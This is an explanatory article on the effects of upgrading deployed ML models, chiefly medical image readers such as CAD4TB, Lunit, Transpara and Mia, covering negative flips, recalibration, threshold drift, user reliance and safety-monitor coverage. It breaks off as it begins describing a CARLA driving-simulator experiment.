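The ensemble needs about 16 times as much computation for each image, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems. The figure also assumes that the old version was already an ensemble, so it does not apply to a hospital that now uses a single network.

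Ensembles may help less when the training data change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examines how often predictions change between models trained on different samples of scientific data. Ensembles of networks that differed only in their random seeds did not consistently reduce these changes, but bagging, which trains each network on a different random sample of the data, reduced them in every repetition. This makes sense if the changes come from the choice of training examples, since averaging over seeds does not vary that choice. The tests did not involve images.

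Interpolation avoids the extra computation by combining the old and new weights in a single network. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, continue training the old model on the enlarged dataset and then calculate

final weights = *α* × old weights + (1 − *α*) × new weights.

A larger *α* keeps the model closer to the old version, which reduces negative flips but eventually loses the improvement in accuracy. Developers can choose *α* without retraining the model for each value.

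Schumann and colleagues tested interpolation only on language tasks. On requests to a virtual assistant, retraining with more data raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%, with a negative flip rate (NFR) of 3.3%. Interpolation reached the same accuracy with an NFR of 1.4%. On banking questions, interpolation had an NFR of 0.8%, compared with 3.0% for retraining alone, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 85.5% compared with 86.2%. Interpolation did not help when the team added a fourth category to a classifier of news articles.

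The method also requires both models to have the same architecture and similar weights, so a company cannot use it when switching to a different type of network. Mixtures of the two models were inaccurate when the new model started from the original pretrained weights instead of the old model's.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for upgrades that add categories. It aims to protect the margin, the gap between the model's output for the correct category and its highest output for any other, which new categories tend to narrow. The method adds a fixed bonus to the outputs for the new categories during training, which forces the network to separate the old ones more clearly, and removes it when the model is in use. It also distils from both the old version and a separate new version trained on all categories.

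In a test that doubled the number of ImageNet categories from 500 to 1,000, the method reduced the NFR on the old categories from 9.15% to 6.09%. A competing method that distilled from eight new models and the old one reached 7.61%. The overall error rate stayed almost the same, at 32.76% compared with 32.88% without treatment.

Within that average, the error rate on the old categories fell from 28.40% to 24.68%, but the error rate on the new ones must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%, since each half of the categories has the same number of test images. The method protected existing users partly by making the model less accurate for those who wanted the new categories. It also requires training an extra model and choosing a suitable bonus for each dataset.

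Some systems keep the old model's predictions and choose between the old and new answers for each case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a related idea to an upgrade that lets a model decline to answer. A safety feature like this can also cause negative flips, if the system refuses questions it used to answer correctly. The method uses a single answering model and sets the abstention threshold to limit how many previously correct answers are lost.

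### Two versions of a mammogram reader

The Norwegian comparison of Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 is an example of flips in a medical product. Larsen and colleagues treated the top score of 10 as high risk. Of 737 screen-detected cancers, the old version gave that score to 642 (87.1%) and the new one to 689 (93.5%). Of 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them, the old version gave it to 90 and the new one to 89.

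These totals conceal changes in both directions:

| | High in both versions | Rose to high | Fell from high | High in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (737) | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 |

If a high score counts as a correct answer, the 35 cancers whose score fell are negative flips and the 81 whose score rose are positive flips. The new version gave a high score to 46 more cancers, but it lost more than two high-scoring cancers for every five it gained. For interval cancers, the total stayed the same even though the result changed for 47 women.

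Of the 11 screen-detected cancers that lost their high score, three had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists, so not all were borderline cases. Six of the ten invasive ones were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking grade, compared with about 24% of invasive screen-detected cancers overall. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to examine such images before an upgrade.

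The 24 interval cancers that fell from the top score may matter more. In 20 of them, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal, so the old version's high score would have been the only warning. It is unclear whether that warning would have led to a diagnosis, because the radiologists might have dismissed it and Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the software had marked the right place.

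The new version also gave high scores to more healthy women. The number of examinations with a score of 10 rose from 11,963 to 12,605. Excluding screen-detected and interval cancers, it rose from 11,231 to 11,827, an increase of 596, or about 5%. That is roughly 13 additional high scores without a diagnosed cancer for each additional cancer that scored 10.

Many of these women already looked suspicious to the radiologists. Among 3,071 women they had recalled for further tests that found no cancer, the number with a score of 10 rose from 774 to 963. This does not mean the upgrade would cause more unnecessary recalls, because radiologists make the final decision and the study used past examinations.

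Part of the increase could come from where the manufacturer sets the cut-off for a score of 10. According to *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer*, which tested version 1.6, the scale is calibrated to put about the same number of examinations in each category. In Norway, the share with the top score rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. But a looser cut-off cannot explain the whole improvement, because the AUC for screen-detected cancers also rose, from 0.949 to 0.976, and AUC does not depend on a cut-off.

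Only the manufacturer could retrain version 1.7, so the comparison has no seed baseline. Without one, it can't show how many of the 35 losses came from the new architecture or data and how many would have occurred if version 1.7 had been retrained with a different random seed. All the images came from one scanner model at two centres, so the balance of gains and losses could differ on other scanners or at other centres.

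### Does it matter which cases go wrong?

One objection to counting negative flips is that only total error matters. A cancer the new version misses is no worse than an equally serious one the old version missed. If the manufacturer had released the versions in the opposite order, every negative flip would have been a positive one, and it seems arbitrary for release order to decide which patients are protected. Accepting a higher error rate to avoid flips would then harm more people in total. This is a practical concern, because in Yan and colleagues' large upgrade, distillation caused nearly five more errors per 100 images.

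A more accurate model can make the whole system less reliable if other parts of the system have adapted to the old model's errors. Staff learn where a model tends to fail, and engineers write rules to catch its usual mistakes. Suppose a model that reads mammograms misses 100 cancers a year, and a second check designed around those misses finds 80 of them, leaving 20 undetected. A new model misses only 80. The check finds 24 of the 30 that the old model also missed, but only 10 of the other 50, which are of an unfamiliar kind. The hospital now fails to detect 46 cancers a year instead of 20.

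*Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes how improving one model can make a second model that uses its output less accurate, even after developers retrain the second one. This can happen when the second model can only separate categories with a straight line, because better input may still be harder to separate that way. It can also happen when the new input requires a more complex second model and there are too few examples to train it.

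This reply changes what should be counted more than it refutes the objection. Total error is a sensible standard if it covers the whole system, including its staff, rules and later models. If nothing depends on which errors the old version makes, a developer has little reason to give up accuracy to preserve its correct answers. If a second check does depend on those errors, redesigning the check may be better than holding back the new model, because the less accurate one makes extra errors for as long as it is in use. But the old version may be safer until the hospital has redesigned the check.

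## Do the old confidence scores and decision thresholds keep their meaning?

Confidence scores and decision thresholds often do not keep their meaning when a system is updated. In Dhaka, a better version of CAD4TB gave the same patients very different scores. A hospital that keeps its old cut-off after such a change may miss more disease or order far more tests. Developers can correct both the scores and the thresholds, but they need labelled cases, and the correction fits only the version, equipment and population that those cases represent.

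### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

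ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Here *n* is the total number of predictions, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Take 1,000 predictions in three bins:

| Average confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 100 | 70% | 10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10, or 4 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom one, but the ECE includes only the size of each difference, not its direction.

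A low ECE does not make a model useful. If 1% of a town's residents have tuberculosis, a program that gives every X-ray a 1% chance of the disease is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify anyone who has it. The average can also hide errors that cancel out. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that the same confidence value can mean different things for different kinds of input. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 50 small lesions and 50 large ones, and is correct on 70% of the small ones and 90% of the large ones. The ECE for these findings is zero, although the model is overconfident about the small ones.

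### Why a fitted temperature expires

A classifier first computes a number called a logit, which can be any real number, and then converts it into a probability. In a yes-or-no task, the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts a logit *z* into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

Training can make logits too large. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by enlarging its logits, which makes it more confident. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose because the network's probabilities had become less trustworthy.

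Temperature scaling is a simple remedy that divides every logit by the same number, the temperature *T*:

probability = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*)).

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the value that gives the lowest loss on labelled images they kept out of training. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%, and the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

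The method also works on medical images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study of cervical cell images in which the method cut the ECE by 85% to 95% for every architecture tested. The paper also warns that an ensemble's answers can change if developers scale each network separately before averaging their probabilities.

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as those the model will later receive. The temperature is also specific to the logits it was fitted on. Suppose a model gives a group of X-rays a raw logit of 3, and the developer has fitted a temperature of 1.5. The scaled logit is 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and the model is right in 88% of these cases. An upgrade then stretches the raw logit to 4.5. With the old temperature, the scaled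 logit is 3 and the confidence is 95%. If the model is still right 88% of the time, it is now overconfident by 7 points, and correcting this would require a temperature of 2.25. The AUC would not reveal the overconfidence, because the order of the cases stays the same.

New training data can also shift the logits up or down. Suppose 10% of the old training images showed a disease but only 5% of the enlarged set do. The odds of disease in the training data fall from 1:9 to 1:19, and a well-trained model's odds for an equally suspicious image fall by the same factor, 9/19. A score of 50% becomes 32%, which is too low for a hospital where 10% of patients still have the disease. Temperature scaling cannot reverse this shift because it only divides the logit by a constant, which leaves a logit of 0 unchanged. Platt scaling, an older method, can reverse it because it also adds a constant to the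 logit.

Input resolution may also affect the logits of an unchanged model. Touvron and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, the averaged activations that reach the final layer vary less at 448 pixels than at 224. The final layer multiplies these activations by fixed weights, so the size of the logits probably changes with resolution, and a temperature fitted at 224 pixels may not suit 448. It is also unclear whether confidence scores keep their meaning after retraining at higher resolution. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found gains for chest X-rays at 512 pixels, but these were in AUC, which does not measure calibration.

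### Are newer and larger models better calibrated?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. But when Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), they found that several of the newest families were both accurate and well calibrated.

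In one experiment, Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a type of ResNet, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the expected calibration error of a smaller network was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for the three datasets, and that of a larger one was 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. This is good evidence that developers can recalibrate a model trained on far more data about as well as its predecessor. But the researchers fitted a new temperature to each model, so these figures do not show that the temperature fitted to a model trained on the smallest dataset would have suited one trained on the largest.

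In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three current architectures tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas older ones are typically overconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (9.4% against 3.8%). Fitting a temperature to each model reduced the error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. A developer who replaced an overconfident model with an underconfident one but kept the old temperature would lower confidence scores that should be raised.

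A correction fitted to clean images can also make confidence scores less reliable when image quality changes. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Damage generally pushes models toward overconfidence. In an underconfident model, this partly cancels the original error, so its ECE falls. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence beforehand, so the damage then makes the model overconfident. For EVA, a current architecture, the ECE was 1.8 points higher with the correction than without it at the fourth level of severity, and 3.4 points higher at the fifth. The correction still helped at mild levels.

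Calibration results on ImageNet also transfer poorly to medical images. On the four medical datasets that Hekler and colleagues tested, both old and new convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that encode medical images, shows that the effect of image damage depends heavily on the kind of image. For one model on photographs of the retina, damage raised the ECE by 12.8 points on average and by 41.8 in the worst case, while on a chest X-ray dataset no model's ECE rose by more than 3.8 points. Across 43 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between loss of calibration and loss of AUC was only 0.63, so a hospital that checked only the AUC could overlook a serious change in the probabilities.

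Making a model larger does not reliably improve its calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger vision-language models from the same families on questions about medical images. The larger models tended to be more accurate, but their calibration was better in 8 of 15 comparisons and worse in 7. Extra fine-tuning data did not reliably improve calibration either, at least in one text classifier. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the expected calibration error was 9.6% with a tenth of the training data and 4.1% with a fifth, but the model was slightly more overconfident with all of the data than with a twentieth of it. These differences were about as large as those between random seeds, so the experiment supports no rule about the best amount of data, though it does support checking calibration again after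 each retraining.

### Prediction sets need recalibration too

Minderer and colleagues list conformal prediction among the alternatives to ECE. It expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers. For an X-ray, the set might contain both "pneumonia" and "fluid in the lung". The set is meant to contain the correct answer in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

To calibrate the threshold, a developer runs the model on labelled images that it was not trained on, say 999 of them. For each image, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so the result is large when the model did badly. The developer then sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. If its value is 0.70, the set for each new image contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. On average, these sets contain the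 correct answer at least 90% of the time, provided the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images and pass through the same model.

The cut-off of 0.30 applies only to that model. If an upgraded version gives the correct answer a probability below 0.30 in 15% of cases, the sets contain that answer only 85% of the time. If this happens in just 4% of cases, the sets contain the correct answer 96% of the time but probably list more alternatives than a doctor needs. The 90% figure is also an average, so even before an upgrade, the sets can contain the correct answer less often for a particular scanner or group of patients.

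Recalibration always requires new model outputs but only sometimes requires new images. If only the model has changed, the developer can run the new version on the same 999 images, unless some of them were used to train it. Models tend to do unusually well on images they were trained on, which would make the prediction sets too small. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. When the researchers trained the part of a model that estimates confidence as far as they could, it was well calibrated on training images and overconfident on others. If the scanner or the patients have changed, the old images no longer represent current cases and the developer has to collect new ones. The same requirements apply to fitting a temperature.

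### The same number, a different test

If a system's scores were calibrated probabilities, a decision threshold could keep representing the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms after an upgrade. Suppose a health service considers a missed case of tuberculosis 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test. It should then test everyone whose chance of having the disease is above 1 in 20, whichever version of the software calculated that chance. The number of cases found might still change.

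Scores from tuberculosis software are not calibrated probabilities of disease. CAD4TB gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 100, and screening programmes send everyone above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test of their sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions on X-rays of 9,912 residents of a rural district in South Africa. Only 99 of them, or 1%, had confirmed tuberculosis, so calibrated probabilities would have averaged about 1%. The median score was 28 with version 5, 35 with version 6 and 11 with version 7.

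The table shows what would have happened at a threshold of 40. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC refer to the 4,976 people with a sputum result, and the last column refers to all participants.

| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed, of 99 | Share sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 20 | 27.0% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 11 | 45.9% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 33 | 10.3% |

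The three versions have almost equal AUCs, so they rank patients about equally well. Yet a programme that kept its threshold while moving from version 6 to version 7 would have missed three times as many cases. The number of sputum tests would also have fallen by more than three quarters, which might at first have looked like an improvement. To come close to an experienced radiologist's sensitivity of 80.8%, the programme would have needed a threshold of 40 with version 5, 47 with version 6 and 20 with version 7.

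Scores can also rise with a new version. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested software from the South Korean company Lunit on 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one.

| Version and cut-off | Cases found, of 280 | False alarms, of 2,428 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
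|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| New version, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| New version, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

Keeping the old cut-off would have halved the specificity and increased the number of tests by 36.4%. The 570 additional tests would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis, or one for every 34 tests, compared with one for every six tests under the old version. A well-funded programme might accept the extra tests, but it could probably have had much the same result by lowering the old version's cut-off, since the two versions performed almost identically wherever sensitivity was above 75%. With the cut-off raised to 0.480, the new version found as many cases as the old one and the difference in specificity was not statistically significant.

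Some upgrades leave the old threshold usable. Qin and colleagues also tested versions 2 and 3 of qXR, a tuberculosis reader from the Indian company Qure.ai, on their X-rays from Dhaka. The threshold that gave 90% sensitivity changed only from 61 to 60, while specificity at that sensitivity rose from 66.8% to 74.2%. A clinic that kept its old threshold would have found about as many cases with fewer unnecessary tests. It would have had to test the new version to know this, because CAD4TB also improved in the same study but needed a new threshold.

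When a new version is more accurate, users have to decide whether to use the improvement to detect more cases or to reduce false alarms. At a specificity of about 70%, the sensitivity of CAD4TB in Dhaka rose from 80.9% with version 6 to 91.5% with version 7, but the threshold had to drop from 69 to 44. A programme short of laboratory tests could instead choose a threshold of 50, which kept sensitivity at 90% with fewer false alarms.

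### Is version 7 better than version 6?

Qin and colleagues found a large improvement in CAD4TB in Dhaka, while Fehr and colleagues found almost none in rural South Africa. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, provide an intermediate result. They combined patients from clinics in South Africa and Lesotho with participants in a household survey in Lesotho, 6,524 people in all. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. Separating the clinics from the survey suggests a pattern:

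| People tested | Cases | AUC, version 6 | AUC, version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms at screening centres, Dhaka | 4,308 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Clinic patients with symptoms, South Africa and Lesotho | 134 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Household survey, Lesotho | 154 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Community screening, rural South Africa | 99 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The improvement was larger among people who came to a clinic or screening centre with symptoms than among residents invited by a survey team. Country alone does not explain the difference, because the AUC also rose among the 542 clinic patients in South Africa, from 0.85 to 0.91. But there were few cases outside Dhaka, and the sites used different X-ray machines, so the pattern is only suggestive.

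Part of the difference between the two studies' results may come from how they confirmed cases. In Dhaka, everyone gave a sputum sample regardless of their X-ray. In rural South Africa, people without symptoms gave one only if their X-ray looked abnormal, which the researchers judged largely by whether version 5 had scored it above 25. If version 7 correctly gave a high score to someone without symptoms whom version 5 had missed, nobody tested that person, so the study could not count the detection as correct. The South African study also had few cases and could have missed a modest improvement, since the 95% confidence interval for version 7's AUC runs from 0.75 to 0.85.

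The three studies are consistent with each other, but together they weaken any general claim that version 7 is better. A health ministry planning to screen whole villages should give more weight to the two smaller improvements than to the result from Dhaka. It should also check which thresholds account for an improvement. The AUC of Lunit's software rose from 0.76 to 0.78, a statistically significant gain, but nearly all of it came from thresholds at which the software would miss between a quarter and three quarters of cases. Few screening programmes would choose such a threshold, and at 90% sensitivity the new version was no better.

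An average can also understate an improvement for particular patients. Tuberculosis leaves scars that software can mistake for active disease, so people who have had it are hard to classify. For them, the AUC of Lunit's software rose from 0.67 to 0.73 with the new version, while it stayed at 0.81 for everyone else. Among men of 55 and over with a history of the disease, it rose from 0.63 to 0.72. Codlin and colleagues compared eight such groups, which increases the risk of a chance finding, but this difference was large enough (*p* < 0.001) to remain significant after a correction for that. In South Africa and Lesotho, CAD4TB's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.76 for people with previous tuberculosis and from 0.87 to 0.89 for those without. Both new versions were still less accurate for people with a history of the disease than the old versions were for people without one.

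### Could a manufacturer convert the old thresholds?

A manufacturer's published list for converting old thresholds to new ones would not be reliable. Nzimande and colleagues found that, for their participants as a whole, 90% sensitivity required a score of 52 with version 6 and 22 with version 7. The results for smaller groups show why replacing 52 with 22 would often fail. The table gives the threshold needed for 90% sensitivity in each group.

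| Group | Cases | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No previous tuberculosis | 230 | 52 | 16 |
| Previous tuberculosis | 58 | 51 | 38 |
| HIV-negative | 143 | 50 | 9 |
| HIV-positive | 122 | 52 | 29 |
| Delft X-ray machine | 69 | 53 | 28 |
| Fujifilm X-ray machine | 65 | 51 | 29 |
| Innomed X-ray machine, first model | 48 | 54 | 7 |
| Innomed X-ray machine, second model | 89 | 52 | 26 |
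| Sedecal X-ray machine | 17 | 53 | 39 |

With version 6, one threshold in the low fifties suited every group. Version 7 ranked patients better overall but needs more local adjustment, because the right threshold ranged from 7 to 39 across groups. A clinic that used a threshold of 22 for everyone with version 7 would find fewer than 90% of cases among people without previous tuberculosis and among HIV-negative people.

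The spread is partly an effect of scale. The middle half of version 6's scores lay between 45 and 61, and version 7's between 3 and 34, so a ten-point gap means less with version 7. Chance also plays a part, because with 17 cases on the Sedecal machine, the threshold for 90% sensitivity depends on the scores of the two lowest-scoring patients. But neither scale nor chance easily explains why people with and without previous tuberculosis needed nearly the same threshold with version 6 but thresholds 22 points apart with version 7.

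A conversion table also assumes that both versions rank patients in the same order, so that each old score corresponds to one new score. An upgrade that improves the AUC must change that order. Two patients with the same old score can then receive very different new scores, as happened to many women when Transpara 2.1 replaced version 1.7.

Local data are a better basis for a new threshold but cost more to collect. Codlin and colleagues report that a research programme hosted by the World Health Organization recommends that users first screen people without the software and use the results to choose a threshold. Users can also adjust the threshold step by step during screening until the software reaches its target. A screening programme may have to repeat either procedure for each release, and CAD4TB's developer updates the software about once a year. Fehr and colleagues note that manufacturers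 do not tell users what has changed between versions. A release that only makes the software faster may need no new threshold, but users cannot tell it apart from one with a retrained network.

### When only the scanner's software changes

A threshold can stop working even if the AI does not change. Between 2016 and 2019, a regional breast screening service in Scotland examined women with five Hologic machines of the same model. Researchers later ran version 2.0.1 of Mia, a commercial mammogram reader, on 55,916 of these examinations. Its AUC was 0.95, but at the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.11 it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

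The manufacturer then used some of the Scottish data to set a new threshold of 0.29. A monthly plot of recalls showed a sudden jump on four of the five machines, each on a different date that coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, roughly three times as high. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a fourfold rise, probably from the same case.

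Because the machines were upgraded on different dates, this is stronger evidence than most comparisons of old and new equipment. If the women attending had changed, or if cancer had become more common, the jumps probably wouldn't have followed each machine's upgrade. The human readers' results also showed no comparable change. The first reader's monthly recall rate was between 3.8% and 6.9% before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it, and sensitivity was 85.4% before and 87.9% after.

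No single threshold could suit both kinds of image, so the manufacturer set a threshold of 0.27 for images from the old machine software and 0.43 for images from the new. On the 45,444 examinations not used to set them, the two thresholds lowered the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. Sensitivity to cancers found at screening also fell, from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first reader's sensitivity was lower, at 86.1%, but that reader recalled only 5.4% of the women.

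Even with this many examinations, the images taken after the upgrade included too few cancers to set the second threshold reliably, so the researchers had to add 35 more. A clinic can see within weeks that its recall rate has jumped, but it needs much longer to collect enough confirmed cancers to choose a new threshold. Until then, it has to use the AI with a threshold it cannot trust, return to the machine's old software, or do without the AI.

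## When are people and safety monitors justified in relying on the new version?

A good record with the old version does not by itself justify relying on the new one in the same way. In the hypothetical hospital, more cancers went undetected after a more accurate model replaced the old one, because the second check was designed around the old model's misses. Users' habits and safety monitors can also become outdated when the model changes.

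### Reliance as a policy

Most users accept some of a system's outputs, check others, and override it when they have good reason to think it is wrong. Suppose a check always reveals an error. Let *c* be the burden of a check and *L* the harm from acting on a wrong output, measured in the same units. If *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, accepting it does an average harm of *pL*, so a check is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If the harm from an error is 20 times the burden of a check, users should check outputs with more than a 5% chance of being wrong and accept the rest. Overriding makes sense when the user disagrees with the system and is more likely to be right.

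Users seldom know *p*, so they estimate it from experience. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how repeated use gives people a mental model of a system, which they use to decide when to rely on it. An upgrade can make that model out of date. For example, staff at a clinic may have learned to check every child's X-ray because the old version of their fracture-detection software often got those wrong, but the new version may make different mistakes.

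| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 800 adults | 16 (2%) | 32 (4%) |
| Errors on 200 children | 40 (20%) | 4 (2%) |
| Accuracy of the software alone | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Errors left if staff check all children | 16 | 32 |
| Errors left if staff check nobody | 56 | 36 |

The new version makes 20 fewer errors, but twice as many get past the staff if they keep their policy. With the new version, neither group has an error rate above 5%, so the best policy is to accept everything. This leaves 36 errors, equivalent to 720 checks. The old version required 200 checks and left 16 errors, equivalent to only 520 checks in total. The clinic is worse off even after its staff have adapted perfectly, because the old version's errors were concentrated in a group they could recognise.

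Staff may also adapt slowly. They accept the software's readings of adults' X-rays without checking them, so they may not find out about the additional errors. Even if they check a random sample, rare errors take a long time to notice. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, they must check 149 cases if the software is wrong once in 50 cases, and about 1,500 if it is wrong once in 500.

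### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how well an update fits what users have already learned. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

The share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right is 1 − NFR/(old accuracy). NFR, the negative flip rate, is the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For the two copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random seed, the result is 1 − 6.44/69.76, or 90.8%. If a top score counts as a correct answer, Transpara 2.1 was also right on 697 of the 732 cancers that version 1.7 got right, or 95.2%.

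On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalising new errors during training, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. According to Hatherley, their work also showed that updates can sharply reduce the accuracy of people and software working together. Performance returned to its earlier level as users learned how the new version behaved. The clinic example shows that users may not always recover in this way, because recovery depends on whether the new errors are as easy to recognise as the old ones.

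A high compatibility score does not guarantee a safe update either. In the clinic, the new version must misread at least 16 adults' X-rays that the old version read correctly. If those are the only negative flips, the score is 928/944, or 98.3%, yet the number of errors that get past the staff doubles. The score gives equal weight to every lost correct answer, although a loss does more harm where users have stopped checking. Counting the errors among outputs that users accept unchecked would measure the danger more directly. Both measures require known correct answers, and Hatherley points out that these aren't always available. Doctors have no universally agreed test for sepsis, for example.

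### Can users tell whether an update helped?

Users may not notice when an update makes a system worse, even with both versions in front of them. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and a simple computer game in which a program collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Over five rounds, participants corrected the program's moves and received an updated version chosen to match their corrections. Most then watched the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the program worse.

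Some people compared the two versions by watching both on the board they had corrected. When an update had lowered the program's average score across 18 boards, these people chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who instead watched a board on which the versions' scores differed most chose the better version 72.7% of the time. The corrected board was misleading because the update had been fitted to it. In a control group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average.

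Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so satisfaction could not be used to tell which demonstrations helped. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it judged a retrained model on the images it had complained about. It would learn more by comparing the old and new versions on images where they disagree, although someone would have to determine which answer was right. The evidence is indirect because the participants were not experts and the game did not involve machine vision.

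A single bad error may not change users' habits much. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people could revise their beliefs after seeing an AI's recommendation. After a recommendation that contradicted something they were almost sure of, they revised their belief on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But adjusting for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations shrank the gap to 0.7 percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant. Participants still moved slightly less towards the AI's recommendation (*p* = 0.021). The analysis covered only the next task, so it does not rule out slower learning.

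*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how users who see an AI do well may expect more of it later, even on a substantially different task. Users of an upgraded system could similarly base their expectations on the old version's reputation, even when it no longer fits the new one.

Better information about updates could help, but Hatherley doubts it would be enough. He calls it "update opacity" when even experts cannot say why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. Developers could issue "update cards" that list changes in performance and known weaknesses, but these may be too general to help with an individual patient. Software could also generate explanations of why two versions disagree, but these would only approximate how the models reached their answers, and they could make users overconfident or overload them with information.

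### A safer driver with a less effective monitor

The same problem can arise when a machine does the checking. A self-driving car may have a controller, which drives, and a separate safety monitor, which brakes if it detects an imminent collision. The monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevents, so

vehicle crash rate = controller crash rate × (1 − coverage).

Estimating the two factors separately takes much less testing than measuring the vehicle's crash rate directly. However, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that it is unsafe to reuse an old coverage figure after the controller changes, because coverage depends on which hazards the controller creates. If further training mainly removes hazards that the monitor handles well, it will handle a larger share of the remaining ones badly.

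They tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions. The team saved five successive versions of it, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with simulated lidar, which the controller did not use, and triggered emergency braking when there was a risk of collision.

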